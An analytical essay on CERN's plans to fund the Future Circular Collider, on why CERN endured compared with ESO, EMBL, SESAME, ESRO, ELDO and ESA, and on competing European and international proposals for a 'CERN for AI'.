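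If the private and EU money both arrived in full, they would total about 3.6 billion francs. That leaves between 1.4 billion and 3.9 billion for the host states and countries outside CERN. Many physicists hope that France and Switzerland will pay a large part of this, because the construction would help the local economy. Switzerland has at least made approval easier. The canton of Geneva held a referendum on CERN in the 1950s, but a 2024 law makes the federal government responsible for approving CERN's strategically important building projects, as E2's *CERN’s new Director-General visits Bern* (2026) notes.

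Non-members would probably send equipment for the FCC, as they did for the LHC, and China might be among them. The Chinese government left a similar collider out of its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Wang Yifang, the physicist leading that project, says he will propose it again in 2030 unless the FCC has been approved. John Ellis, the former CERN theorist who criticised the break with Russia, would welcome Chinese help with the FCC if the two sides can overcome the political obstacles.

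### Physicists who want something else

Theorists expected the Higgs boson, or something that played the same role, to appear within the LHC's energy range, so physicists were almost certain to learn something important from the machine. The FCC's first stage will certainly measure the Higgs boson more precisely, but nobody can say whether the proton collider that follows would find any new particles.

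Most particle physicists would like both stages of the Future Circular Collider, but many of the more than two dozen researchers Nature interviewed thought the plan too slow and too expensive. Halina Abramowicz, who led the previous European strategy review, asked whether physicists should give up the next 50 years for a "toy" that might not solve their problem. Jochen Schieck, an Austrian member of the Council, thought it unfair to set a research programme for his grandchildren.

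The main alternative is a straight collider for electrons and positrons. Jenny List of DESY, the German accelerator laboratory, says that one in a tunnel of 21 to 33 kilometres could cost less than half as much as the FCC's first stage. It could also study how two Higgs bosons affect each other, which the FCC's first stage could not do directly. FCC supporters reply that a straight tunnel could not later hold a large proton collider. List answers that engineers could lengthen the tunnel or install a better kind of accelerator. Others would rather reach high energies sooner. Tulika Bose, who works on the LHC, suggests skipping the electron machine. John Womersley, a former head of a British research council, would close the LHC in 2035 and spend the savings on magnets for the proton collider.

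Probably the most influential argument for the FCC is that it would provide work for more people than a straight collider. It would have four places where beams collide, each with its own large detector, while a straight collider can serve only one experiment at a time. About 15,000 researchers and support staff have gathered around the LHC's experiments, and Abramowicz thinks the wish to keep them employed is the real reason many physicists support the circular design. That reason is less cynical than it sounds, because CERN depends on institutes in many countries that build detectors and then defend the laboratory to their own governments. A machine with room for only a quarter of them would be cheaper but would have fewer supporters.

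Some of the critics also object to how CERN chose the FCC. They say that the 2020 strategy asked only for a feasibility study, and that the management treated this as a decision. Some felt pressure to support the FCC, with the argument being that governments do not fund physicists who quarrel among themselves. Fabiola Gianotti, the Director-General until the end of 2025, answered that CERN was also studying linear and muon colliders, and a spokesperson said that over the years it had spent almost three times as much on linear colliders as on the FCC. The unanimous vote of 2026 settled which machine CERN will ask for, but the critics' cheaper designs remain options if the money falls short.

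### More than the normal budget

CERN built LEP and the LHC without a lasting increase in its members' contributions. Its members have kept paying roughly the same amount for decades, and CERN has used this steady income to build very large machines by borrowing, waiting and closing older ones. The Future Circular Collider needs the same steady payments and several billion francs more. No group of members has raised that much extra money since CERN began, and the Council cannot make them do so.

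If the members refuse, CERN will find it harder than before to offer them a smaller version. Adams and Llewellyn Smith both won approval for a ring with some of its magnets missing, because engineers could add the others later. A circular tunnel can't be used until it is complete, so the members would have to pay for most of the digging before they got any scientific results. A cheaper plan would probably require a different machine, which would reopen an argument that CERN's physicists have only just finished.

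## Why CERN lasted, tested on the bodies modelled on it

People who have run or studied CERN give at least seven reasons why it has lasted. It is hard to choose among them by looking at CERN alone, because CERN has had all seven advantages for most of its life. But governments have modelled other scientific organisations on CERN. These had some of the advantages but not others, and one of them collapsed within ten years.

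### The explanations on offer

Outsiders most often attribute CERN's longevity to its treaty. Chatham House argues that the Convention and direct payments from governments give CERN more protection from political pressure than even national laboratories have. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* also attributes CERN's growth to its binding treaty. *An Exploration of Possible Governance Models* (2021), which compares structures for a future network of gravitational-wave observatories, calls a convention like CERN's a "very durable, powerful and inflexible commitment". Europhysics News stresses financial stability, which CERN owes as much to its income-based scale of contributions as to the treaty.

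Another possibility is that CERN lasted because it was cheap. *Continuity and Change in the Politics of European Scientific Collaboration* (Hallonsten, 2012) draws on the historian Dominique Pestre to explain why CERN's first decade was so easy. CERN added to national programmes without replacing them, so it did not threaten their budgets, and European economies were booming. The cost per country stayed modest afterwards.

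John Kendrew, the biologist who later recommended cutting Britain's payments to CERN, thought its accelerator was a great political advantage. "You couldn't do that nationally," he told an interviewer from EMBL, the biology laboratory he had helped found.

Herwig Schopper, the former Director-General, points to CERN's focus on basic research. In *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015), he calls co-operation in such research relatively easy because neither armies nor companies need to keep it secret. Rabi had reasoned similarly when he left a reactor out of his proposal.

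CERN's tunnels and older accelerators also made each new machine cheaper to build in Geneva than elsewhere. Hallonsten adds that the Super Proton Synchrotron absorbed most national budgets for particle physics. After that, DESY in Hamburg was the only other European centre for such experiments, and few physicists had a national machine to defend against CERN.

Scientists also had influence inside CERN's Council. *Reflections on Europe in Space* (Krige and Russo, 1994) describes how the British Foreign Office tried in the early 1960s to get governments to agree a spending limit among themselves, bypassing their own delegates. CERN's managers defeated the plan with the help of a group of civil servants and senior scientists at the centre of the Council.

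Finally, Europeans wanted to catch up with the United States. Krige thinks this ambition helped physicists work with German colleagues whom many of them resented. Armin Hermann documented some of that resentment in his research on CERN's first appointments.

### Telescopes in Chile

The European Southern Observatory (ESO), which builds and runs telescopes in Chile, is the closest copy of CERN. Belgium, France, West Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden founded it in 1962. Its treaty, reprinted in the UK government's *Convention establishing a European Organization for Astronomical Research in the Southern Hemisphere* (2003), cites CERN's Convention for its rule basing contributions on national income, and caps each member's share at a third of the total. One of each country's two delegates must be an astronomer, whereas CERN's members send a scientist only by custom. Members could not give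 notice of withdrawal for ten years, three years longer than at CERN.

The observatory was going to cost only about $5 million, but it nearly failed to start. Krige recounts that the war in Algeria had drained the French treasury, and in November 1958 French astronomers stopped attending the planning meetings. Britain had already withdrawn because it preferred a Commonwealth observatory in Australia. Germany offered to pay 49 per cent if Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden paid 17 per cent each. But the smaller countries, especially the Netherlands, were uneasy about joining an organisation that Germany would dominate.

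The Ford Foundation, an American charity, broke the deadlock in 1959 by offering $1 million if at least four of the five governments took part. One of its directors, Shepard Stone, then used his contacts in Paris to bring France in. A low price was therefore not enough to persuade governments to join. One large country could also have afforded the telescope by itself, since Germany was ready to pay for half of it.

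ESO has been stable since then. *Organisation, status and forward look* (Barcons, 2026), by ESO's Director-General, lists 16 members and an income of €236 million for 2026, which ESO adjusts each year to keep its purchasing power. The 1962 treaty lets members stay out of additional programmes, but in practice every member joins all of them. Barcons admits that the Council can take a long time to agree on common goals. He says that when members approve a new observatory they also agree to pay for it, so ESO can plan a telescope over twenty years or more.

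ESO did this without CERN's advantage of using old accelerators to supply particles to new ones. Old telescopes don't help new ones in this way, and ESO built its second observatory on a different mountain from its first. The savings from reusing machines may have helped CERN survive, but ESO shows that an organisation can last without them.

### A laboratory with no big machine

In Florence in 1950, Rabi suggested shared laboratories for biology and computing as well as physics. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had turned to biology after Hiroshima, fled to CERN during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and proposed that biologists copy CERN. They soon set up a private association, EMBO, which ran courses and gave fellowships, but they did not get their laboratory, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), until 1974.

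EMBL's history of its first twenty years (1994) attributes the difficulty to biologists not needing accelerators. A government could fund biology at home with whatever it was willing to spend. EMBL's *Molecular biology as a force for peace* (2017) adds that some of Kendrew's colleagues feared a central laboratory would take money from national ones. Kendrew and his allies tried to make biology look more like physics. By the late 1960s they were arguing that instruments should make up at least half of the laboratory's work.

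Governments signed the agreement in May 1973. Europhysics News reported that they had modelled it on the CERN Convention and committed themselves for seven years. Construction would cost 11 million accounting units, each worth about a dollar, and running costs would rise to 4.2 million a year. Germany gave a site in Heidelberg and 12 million marks. The plan also included outstations beside the accelerator in Hamburg and a research reactor in Grenoble, so that the biologists could use large machines others had paid for.

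EMBL then did well. It began with nine European countries and Israel as members, and Latvia became its 29th member in 2023, according to EMBO's *Foundation of EMBL and appointment of its first Director General*. Nature (2004) reported that EMBL's budget had more than quadrupled since 1981 and that scientists cited its work more than that of any other molecular biology institution outside the United States.

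EMBL still had bitter fights over money. In the early 1990s Italy threatened to leave unless EMBL created laboratories in Italy, and EMBL agreed. CERN could not do the same in 1970, when Germany wanted to host CERN's new accelerator. Governments are harder to persuade to found a laboratory that has no central machine, but such a laboratory can more easily give an unhappy member a facility of its own. Kendrew's argument is therefore a better explanation of why governments founded CERN so quickly than of why they stayed.

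### SESAME

SESAME, in Jordan, is a ring in which circulating electrons give off intense X-rays for research on materials, living tissue and archaeological objects. The American Physical Society notes that it borrowed parts of CERN's governing structure. Its members set it up under UNESCO in 2004 and opened it in 2017. They include Israel, Iran, the Palestinian Authority and Türkiye, and there were eight in 2023, according to Europhysics News.

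SESAME's members needed a lot of outside help to build it. Germany donated parts of a ring it had closed in Berlin, and the European Union paid for some of the new magnets. Sanctions have at times stopped Iran from transferring its contribution. The members have stayed together despite far worse hostility than there was among CERN's founders, which suggests that scientific co-operation can survive bad relations. But CERN's rules only divide a bill among countries able and willing to pay it. SESAME also opened too recently to be much of a test of durability.

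### The European fusion laboratory that nobody built

In 1958 CERN considered moving into nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun and that physicists hoped would generate electricity. *Fusion Divided* (2024) reconstructs the episode from the archives. The case is valuable because it involved the same governments and many of the same people that had founded CERN four years earlier.

John Adams, then building the Proton Synchrotron, led a study group that looked into a joint European fusion centre. CERN's managers were interested partly because the accelerator was nearly finished and they did not want to lose their engineers. But Patrick Blackett, a British scientific adviser, warned of trouble over patents. Britain had a lead in fusion and a new nuclear defence agreement with the United States, and did not want to share too much with the rest of Europe. By May 1959 the managers were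 suggesting that CERN should stay out of a field with commercial and strategic importance.

Physicists also had no obvious machine to build. They were trying several ways of holding the hot gas in place with magnets, and none worked well, so it made sense for different laboratories to try different methods. As late as 1968 Bas Pease, who ran Britain's fusion laboratory at Culham, saw "no pressing need for a single central facility such as that at CERN". Two years later Britain's atomic energy authority concluded that the work would soon require very large equipment and closer co-operation. European countries then built a shared machine, the Joint European Torus, at Culham.

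The fusion case supports both Schopper's explanation and Kendrew's, and the two are hard to separate. Governments agreed to share when the equipment became too large, even though fusion was still expected to have commercial value one day. But by then the prospect of a working power station had receded, which presumably made secrecy less attractive. Britain had also joined the European Community in 1973.

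### Facilities without a fixed scale

Two X-ray facilities whose members had to bargain over their shares of the costs give some idea of how useful CERN's formula for contributions is. At the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility in Grenoble, whose members signed its convention in 1988, Britain offered to pay 7 per cent, although British scientists were likely to be among the heaviest users. Hallonsten reports that the other countries protested and got Britain to pay 14 per cent, which they still thought too low.

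The European XFEL, an X-ray laser in Hamburg, had a worse problem because countries had little reason to pay more than the minimum for joining, 1 per cent of the construction cost. EU competition rules now forbid new facilities from guaranteeing members a share of the contracts, and the countries did not want to divide time on the machine by nationality. A small contributor that doubled its payment would also have gained hardly any influence. Under the 2009 agreement, Germany held 53.6 per cent of the shares and Russia 23.1 per cent, while none of the other ten countries had more than 4 per cent. Massimo Altarelli, who managed the project, called this a "perverted mechanism".

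CERN's members have the same incentive to pay as little as possible, but the formula leaves them no choice about their own share. Both X-ray facilities were built without a formula, so one is not essential. But without one, each new project gives governments another chance to bargain, and the host may have to cover much of the cost.

### ESRO and its contracts

European governments set up two space organisations under treaties signed in 1962, which took effect in early 1964. The European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) built scientific satellites, and the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) was supposed to build a rocket.

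ESRO had ten members and a Council like CERN's. Edoardo Amaldi helped to found both organisations, and Pierre Auger became ESRO's first Director-General. Krige and Russo explain that governments, led by Britain, wanted to keep ESRO's budget from rising as CERN's had. They limited its spending to 1,500 million French francs, about $306 million, over its first eight years. Within that limit, the Council had to agree unanimously on a spending ceiling for each three-year period and then adopt each annual budget by a two-thirds majority.

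These limits did not make ESRO stable, because its members cared more about who got the contracts. They wanted space work to build up their electronics and aircraft industries, and each expected its share of the technically interesting contracts to match its share of the budget. By the mid-1960s France had a return coefficient of about 2, while Italy's was about 0.75 and those of Spain and Denmark were between 0.3 and 0.4. In 1968 Italy refused to pay for two satellites because their cost had risen sharply and its firms had little part in them. Spain threatened to leave the same year, and Denmark made the same threat in 1970.

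CERN's members also complain about contracts, and some have coefficients just as low. But a government that gets few contracts from CERN still has physicists who need the accelerator. Space scientists had other choices, because the United States had offered since 1959 to launch European instruments on its own rockets, and the larger countries had national space programmes. Krige calls European collaboration an option in space research, in contrast to high-energy physics.

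ESRO's scientists used their considerable influence to keep the organisation weak. They feared that a strong scientific staff, perhaps like CERN's, would get better resources than the universities, so they confined ESRO's staff mostly to engineering and management. The engineers had little reason to remain loyal to pure science. When communications satellites became promising after 1965, the engineers and several governments welcomed the shift towards them. Within two decades science accounted for only a tenth of the European space budget.

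### Why ELDO failed

ELDO's seven members were Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Australia. Britain had cancelled its Blue Streak missile in 1960 and wanted to reuse it as the first stage of a satellite launcher. France would build the second stage, West Germany the third and Italy a test satellite. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, hoped the project would help Britain join the Common Market. President de Gaulle hoped to learn about British and American rocketry and use it in French missiles.

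Each government in ELDO placed the contracts for its own part of the rocket, and ELDO's staff could do little more than check the cost estimates. By one eyewitness account, the stages travelled separately to the launch site in French Guiana in 1971, each with its own national team and monitoring software. The rocket exploded shortly after lift-off. According to daviddarling.info, an online encyclopedia, Britain and Italy had already pulled out of the project in 1969. ELDO's budget had grown almost fourfold, and the organisation had not put any satellites into orbit when its members closed it in 1973.

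Krige shows that experts disagreed about the project, though people often blame politicians for ignoring them. Amaldi warned in 1961 that it would be very difficult to match three stages and a satellite built in four countries. But a German panel of scientists, engineers and industrialists recommended the project unanimously, and the German government joined only after reading its report.

Krige's own explanation is more convincing. Britain had a rocket that was almost ready, while Germany was starting from nothing, so it was hard to put the whole project under one management. Governments also wanted to control what their partners learned, because the technology had military and commercial uses. By keeping charge of its own stage, each country could decide how much to reveal. The military uses were also why neutral Sweden and Switzerland joined ESRO but refused to join ELDO.

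Countries can build parts of one machine separately and have it work, as institutes in dozens of countries did with the LHC's detectors. Their physicists had no reason to hide designs from one another, and they planned each detector together before anyone built a piece of it. ELDO's members divided the work partly to avoid sharing their knowledge, and they had nobody with the authority to make the pieces fit.

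### How the European Space Agency kept its members

By the end of 1970 France was threatening to leave ESRO unless all its partners supported a European launcher. Britain, which thought it cheaper to buy American launches, said that in that case it would threaten to leave too, and Sweden and Switzerland took the same position. The Dutch replied that "unanimity cannot be commanded and participation cannot be compulsory."

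Ministers settled the dispute with two package deals, in 1971 and 1973, that let each country choose its programmes. France took on most of the cost and responsibility for a new rocket, Ariane, and Germany did the same for Europe's contribution to the American space shuttle programme. Only the science programme was compulsory, because the members feared too few countries would otherwise pay for it. In 1975 they combined ESRO and what remained of ELDO into the European Space Agency (ESA).

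ESA also promises its members work for their industries, which CERN does not. Its Convention sets an ideal return coefficient of 1, meaning that a country's share of contracts matches its share of contributions. If a country's coefficient falls below 0.8, the Director General has to propose a remedy, and if that fails, restoring the balance can take precedence over the normal rules for awarding contracts. This presumably raises prices and leads to awkward divisions of work. Krige regards members' freedom to choose programmes as essential to ESA's survival.

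The encyclopedia article *European Space Agency* gives ESA 23 members and a budget of about €8.3 billion for 2026, roughly six times what CERN's members pay. In November 2025 its ministers approved €22.07 billion for three years, almost all that the Director General had asked for. SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Member States Pledge Record Level of Funding* (2025) reports that Britain, Sweden and Romania reduced their payments and other members made up the difference. Britain could not have reduced its payments to CERN without the other members' agreement.

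ESA has lasted even though it is expensive and its members value it for industry and increasingly for defence. This weakens the argument that CERN survived mainly because it was cheap or because its results had no commercial value. But ESA's members had to give up much of what makes CERN simple. Its managers have to find member states to subscribe to most programmes, and they usually get only 90 to 93 per cent of the money they request.

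### The six bodies compared

| Body | Founded | Members | Funding rule | Outcome | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESO | 1962 | 5 at first, 16 in 2026 | National income, with a cap of one-third | Stable; building a very large telescope | Treaty and predictable shares |
| EMBL | 1974 | 10 at first, 29 in 2023 | National income | Grew after a slow start | A big machine helps with founding more than with lasting |
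| SESAME | 2004 | 8 in 2023 | Members' contributions, with donated equipment and outside grants | Opened in 2017 | Rules do not replace members able to pay |
| ESRO | 1964 | 10 | National income, under strict ceilings | Became part of ESA in 1975 | Commercial value causes disputes over contracts |
| ELDO | 1964 | 7 | Agreed shares; each state placed its own contracts | Closed in 1973 with nothing in orbit | Military and commercial value discourages sharing |
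| ESA | 1975 | 23 in 2026 | National income for science; members choose what to pay for most other programmes | Still growing | Choice and industrial return can make up for commercial rivalry |

### How much the comparison can prove

Six organisations are very few for testing seven explanations. Hallonsten gives a similar warning about his own study of four facilities. The six are also not independent of one another. Amaldi and Auger worked on both CERN and ESRO, and two officials who helped set up CERN also promoted ESO. If these organisations did well because unusually capable people founded them, the rules may deserve less credit than they seem to.

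The possible causes also varied together, so their effects are hard to separate. ELDO had valuable technology, weak central management, members at very different levels of skill, and rockets that exploded. Any of these might have been enough to end it. Krige questions whether "failure" is the right word, since France learned from ELDO how not to run a rocket project and then led the work on Ariane. Success can be a cause of survival as well as a result, because governments are more willing to pay for a laboratory that produces discoveries. CERN's *Echo calling* gives much of the credit for the laboratory's survival to machines that worked and to the visiting physicists who used them.

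Historians have also written more about organisations that lasted than about proposals that never got past a committee. The fusion laboratory is an exception because CERN kept the papers. Other plans may have had a good treaty, a fair formula and enthusiastic scientists and still failed.

With those reservations, the evidence supports the following conditions to different degrees.

- Members need something that they cannot easily get at home or from another country. The evidence is strong for founding an organisation, given the delay over EMBL and the failure of the fusion plan, but weak for keeping one going, since EMBL lasted without a central machine.
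- A formula settles each member's share in advance. Strong: CERN and ESO have avoided the bargaining that went on over the two X-ray facilities, although those facilities also survived.
- Either the results have little commercial or military value, or members can choose their programmes and expect contracts in return. Strong: ESRO and ELDO ran into trouble without these arrangements, and ESA has lasted with them.
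- One management controls the central machine and its contracts. Weak, because only ELDO clearly lacked this and it had several other faults, but Krige's account makes the condition plausible.
- A treaty makes it slow to leave. Weak on its own: ELDO had a treaty too.
- The cost to each country is small. Weak: ESO was cheap and nearly failed to start, while ESA is expensive and has grown.
- Existing equipment makes the next project cheaper. Weak outside CERN, since ESO did without it.
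- Scientists take part in decisions. Weak: they strengthened CERN but helped to keep ESRO weak.
- Members want to match the United States. Weak: this wish helped to start most of these organisations, including ELDO, and in space it divided France from Britain.

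## What people propose when they ask for a CERN for AI

Supporters of a "CERN for AI" disagree about what the shared laboratory would be for. In 2026 the Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, counted 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that used the name. The count appears in a reply below *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post's author drafted the reply with an AI model. According to the reply, the institute found that people used the name for a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to secure computing power for Europe, and a joint project to build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

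This confusion goes back to at least 2023, when Wright compared several proposals as part of a course on AI governance. Wright found some of them vague and could not tell whether their supporters wanted to make AI safer or more capable. Their aim affects how much of CERN they could copy, because a computer for universities needs little secrecy, while a laboratory that builds the world's most powerful AI would need a great deal.

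### Shared computers for researchers

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made one of the earliest proposals, in the New York Times in July 2017. He thought university laboratories were too small to solve the hardest problems in AI and that companies had other priorities. He wanted an international project, modeled on CERN, to teach machines to read and make the result a public good.

The idea spread in two waves. *CERN for AI*, a page from CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories, lists 26 articles and reports related to the idea. Most of the early ones, including India's national AI strategy, date from 2017 to 2019. The list has nothing from 2021 or 2022, but it has eight entries from June 2023 alone, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. One of the eight is a letter to the Financial Times that called talk of a CERN for AI "just rhetoric".

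In 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open data for training AI, petitioned for a public supercomputer with about 100,000 AI chips. Researchers would have used it to train large models and release them openly. Other academics have suggested that small groups of elite universities share computing centres costing $10 million to $100 million. Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, thinks these budgets are too small by a factor of at least 100. Multiplying them by 100 gives $1 billion to $10 billion, and the LHC's construction cost falls in the middle of that range. He also thinks such groups would miss much of the talent at other universities, and he points to the LHC and the James Webb Space Telescope as evidence that scientists can organise something larger.

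This version is the closest to how CERN works from day to day. One organisation would build and run a shared machine, and visiting researchers would use it and publish their findings. Companies could carry on as before, but they would still control the most capable models unless governments kept the shared machine as large as the companies' own.

### CAIRNE's campaign for a European laboratory

CLAIRE, now called CAIRNE, has campaigned for a CERN for AI since 2018. Its plan combines publicly owned infrastructure with advanced research and "pre-competitive" development, meaning work that companies can share before they start competing with products.

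Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE's board, compare Europe's position in AI with its position in physics after the Second World War. They argue that Europe is again losing scientists to the United States and that no European country can catch up by itself. They want a coalition of EU members and like-minded countries to found a single research centre. CAIRNE attributes CERN's success to the following six features.

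1. An international treaty gives CERN political legitimacy and financial stability.
2. No company, single country or outside body such as the European Commission controls CERN, and all its money is public.
3. Each member sends both a scientific and a political delegate to the Council.
4. The treaty makes CERN's funding substantial and stable, so its projects can last for decades.
5. CERN has its people, money and equipment in one place.
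6. Scientists from all over Europe spend time at CERN and take what they have learned back to their own institutions.

The list makes CERN look more secure than it is. The treaty does not fix the total budget, and the members cut it soon after approving the LHC. Governments could stop sending a scientific delegate. Private donors have already offered money for CERN's next collider.

CAIRNE does not mention CERN's scale of contributions, its duty to publish or its ban on military work. Hoos and Irgens want the new laboratory to restore Europe's technological sovereignty, and a government that funds it for that reason may not want all its results published.

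### Von der Leyen takes up the phrase

In her July 2024 programme for a second term, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a way similar to CERN. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a Euractiv headline from the same month, according to which she had given a nod to a €100 billion proposal for a CERN for AI.

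In February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen applied the comparison to a different plan, InvestAI, which she announced at the AI summit in Paris. It aimed to raise €200 billion for AI from the EU, industry and other sources. The EU's share was €20 billion, for very large computing centres called gigafactories. The Commission described this partnership with industry as akin to a CERN for AI.

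Research Professional News' *Cern for AI seen as a positive step* (2025) collected reactions. One interviewee thought the EU should build on EuroHPC, its existing supercomputing partnership, instead of "reinventing the wheel". Max Reddel, who works on advanced AI at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, found the amount very promising but wanted to know where the centres would be and how they would be run.

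A research council decides which scientists get money, and a gigafactory rents or allocates computing time. Neither has to employ researchers to work together on a common problem, whereas CAIRNE's laboratory would.

### A €35 billion institute

Reddel's think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, has published the most detailed design for a European institute. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* criticises earlier proposals for covering only the use of AI in science and universities. The think tank wants an institute that builds world-leading general-purpose models and could win the EU a market share worth trillions of euros.

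The plan assumes that safer AI would help Europe's economy grow. European companies use AI much less than American ones, and the think tank believes this is partly because they do not trust the available systems. If the institute could build models that hospitals and manufacturers trusted, more of them would use AI, and Europe would profit from its safety research. This is plausible for hospitals but less clear for ordinary offices, where people already use American models despite their faults.

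*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the proposed AI institute at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. In *EU needs a CERN moment*, the Centre for Future Generations compares this sum to a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme. The sum is also about twice the expected cost of the first stage of CERN's Future Circular Collider, which CERN would spread over roughly 17 years. Each year, the AI institute would need seven to nine times what CERN's Member States now pay.

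Most of the core funding would come from the EU, the member countries and selected companies. Companies could also pay for individual programmes. The institute would earn money by renting out computing capacity and licensing its technology, although CERN earns very little from its own licences.

#### How it would choose its research

Petropoulos and colleagues would have the institute manage research like ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, rather than like CERN. ARPA paid for the forerunner of the internet. An agency of this kind hires programme directors for a limited time and lets them choose a difficult goal. The directors fund outside teams to pursue it and can move the money when an approach fails.

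The designers chose this model because they expect most programmes to fail. They write that the institute would be worth having even if only about a tenth of its programmes met their goals. CERN can't work this way because it builds one large accelerator at a time and thousands of physicists depend on it, so engineers and committees spend years making sure it will work. AI researchers can try many ideas on the same computers and abandon the bad ones within months.

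Under ARPA's method, researchers stay in their own universities and companies, which makes it hard to keep dangerous work secure. The institute would therefore have two tracks. Programme directors would fund open work with universities and industry, while in-house teams would handle research that needed close collaboration or strict security. At least a quarter of spending on staff and computing would go to basic research, such as working out what happens inside a model or building systems with mathematical limits on their behaviour. This minimum is meant to prevent money from being diverted to quick commercial applications.

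The think tank's earlier plan (Centre for Future Generations, 2024) called for a single site for the researchers, one to five separate computing centres, several levels of security and a screening process for private investors. CERN could not separate its staff from its equipment in this way. A physicist can analyse LHC data in Warsaw, but the engineers who run the accelerator need to be near it. AI researchers can use a computer hundreds of kilometres away, so the case for putting them at one site has more to do with collaboration and secrecy than with the equipment.

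#### Who would control it

The first members would be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. They would control the institute through a Member Representative Board. Two boards of independent experts would advise it, one on whether the work still served the institute's mission and the other on scaling up and releasing models. Other countries could join later in lower tiers, with less access to sensitive technology.

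Much of this resembles CERN's Council, where governments also make the decisions and take advice from experts. But Petropoulos and colleagues prefer a different legal form, a Joint Undertaking such as EuroHPC, which the EU can create by regulation under Article 187 of its main treaty. The EU could set up such a body much faster than a dozen parliaments could ratify a new convention, but it could also amend or close the body through its own legislation. The design fails CAIRNE's standards on the treaty and on public funding, even though Petropoulos and colleagues call it a CERN for AI.

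### What the EU had set up by late 2026

The EU has several smaller schemes, which divide the work of a laboratory among them.

The oldest are the AI Factories, a network of supercomputers and support services for start-ups and researchers. Petropoulos and colleagues note that the maximum computing investment in each was €400 million, enough for about 5,000 of the best chips available in early 2025. OpenAI was then building clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

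The gigafactories are supposed to close that gap. In February 2025 the Commission planned four, each with about 100,000 chips. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reports that the EU invited bids for seven in July 2026. They will help European companies train large models, but seven sites run with private partners are nearly the opposite of one public laboratory.

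RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) is for scientists who use AI. The Commission launched it in November 2025 as a pilot with €107 million from Horizon Europe. It is a virtual institute that coordinates computing time, data and training for researchers who stay where they are. The Centre for Future Generations had asked for a central site with its own research teams and concentrated computing power, as well as a network of outside researchers, but the Commission took up only the network. *AI in the EGI e-infrastructure* (Sipos, Andreozzi and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for that choice. Its authors, who work for EGI, a federation of computing centres for research, argue that scientists now spend less effort on training models than on adapting them to particular fields. For that work, scientists may need specialists in their own subject more than a central laboratory.

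In October 2025 the Commission also announced a Frontier AI Initiative, which would bring together Europe's leading companies and researchers to work on the most capable models. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites it as one sign that the idea of a CERN for AI has more political support in Europe than ever.

Hoos and Irgens argue that none of this amounts to a CERN for AI. They accuse the Commission of "playing with words" and describe its AI programme for science as largely a bundle of research grants. Their criticism is fair when judged by their six points. RAISE has no site of its own and depends on a research programme that ends in 2027. The gigafactories need private investors, and neither scheme is based on a treaty among the participating states. It is hard to name a feature of CERN that the gigafactories have, apart from expensive shared equipment, even if the Commission could answer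 that it promised something "akin to" CERN.

#### The laboratory announced in December 2026

Seven governments came closer to a CERN for AI on 2 December 2026. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, according to the French presidency's statement *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). They will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory.

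Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory will start in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion in initial funding. It will work on frontier models and try to reduce Europe's dependence on American and Chinese suppliers. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be non-profit and that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. If both figures refer to the same budget, companies will provide most of the money and governments will mainly provide computing time.

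Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote from a French press report, puts the computing time at 100 million chip-hours a year and says the laboratory will do open research on new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. If the number is right, that is about 11,400 chips running continuously. This is enough for serious experiments, but only about a ninth the size of the clusters OpenAI was building almost two years earlier.

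Unlike the Commission's other schemes, EFAI has a group of governments that chose to found a laboratory together. But its private commitments come to €160 million a year, less than Germany alone pays CERN, and CAIRNE's second point would rule out private funding altogether. The laboratory is also far too small to be the institute the Centre for Future Generations designed. Its founders can't afford to compete with larger companies on size, so they have presumably decided to look for new methods those companies have missed.

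Some Europeans who once wanted a public competitor have changed their minds. Beneath an article in the newsletter Silicon Continent, a co-author of a paper on a CERN for AI wrote that they had "definitely moved away" from a publicly funded effort to compete directly with the leading laboratories, but thought Europe should be building more computing capacity. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), whose contributors include the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager, also calls for more capacity. Its target is for Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, as Stanciuc reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year* (2026). Europe could reach that target with private data centres and no joint laboratory.

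### An international laboratory for AI safety

Outside Europe, people who call for a CERN for AI usually worry more about dangerous AI than about falling behind. Their more modest proposals would bring researchers together to make AI safer and leave building it to companies.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, compares several bodies that governments might create. Its authors came from universities and two leading AI companies, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One of the proposed bodies, the AI Safety Project, would bring leading researchers and engineers together for technical work on AI safety and give them computing power and access to advanced models, which few academics have. The paper cites CERN as a model, along with ITER, the international fusion project in France.

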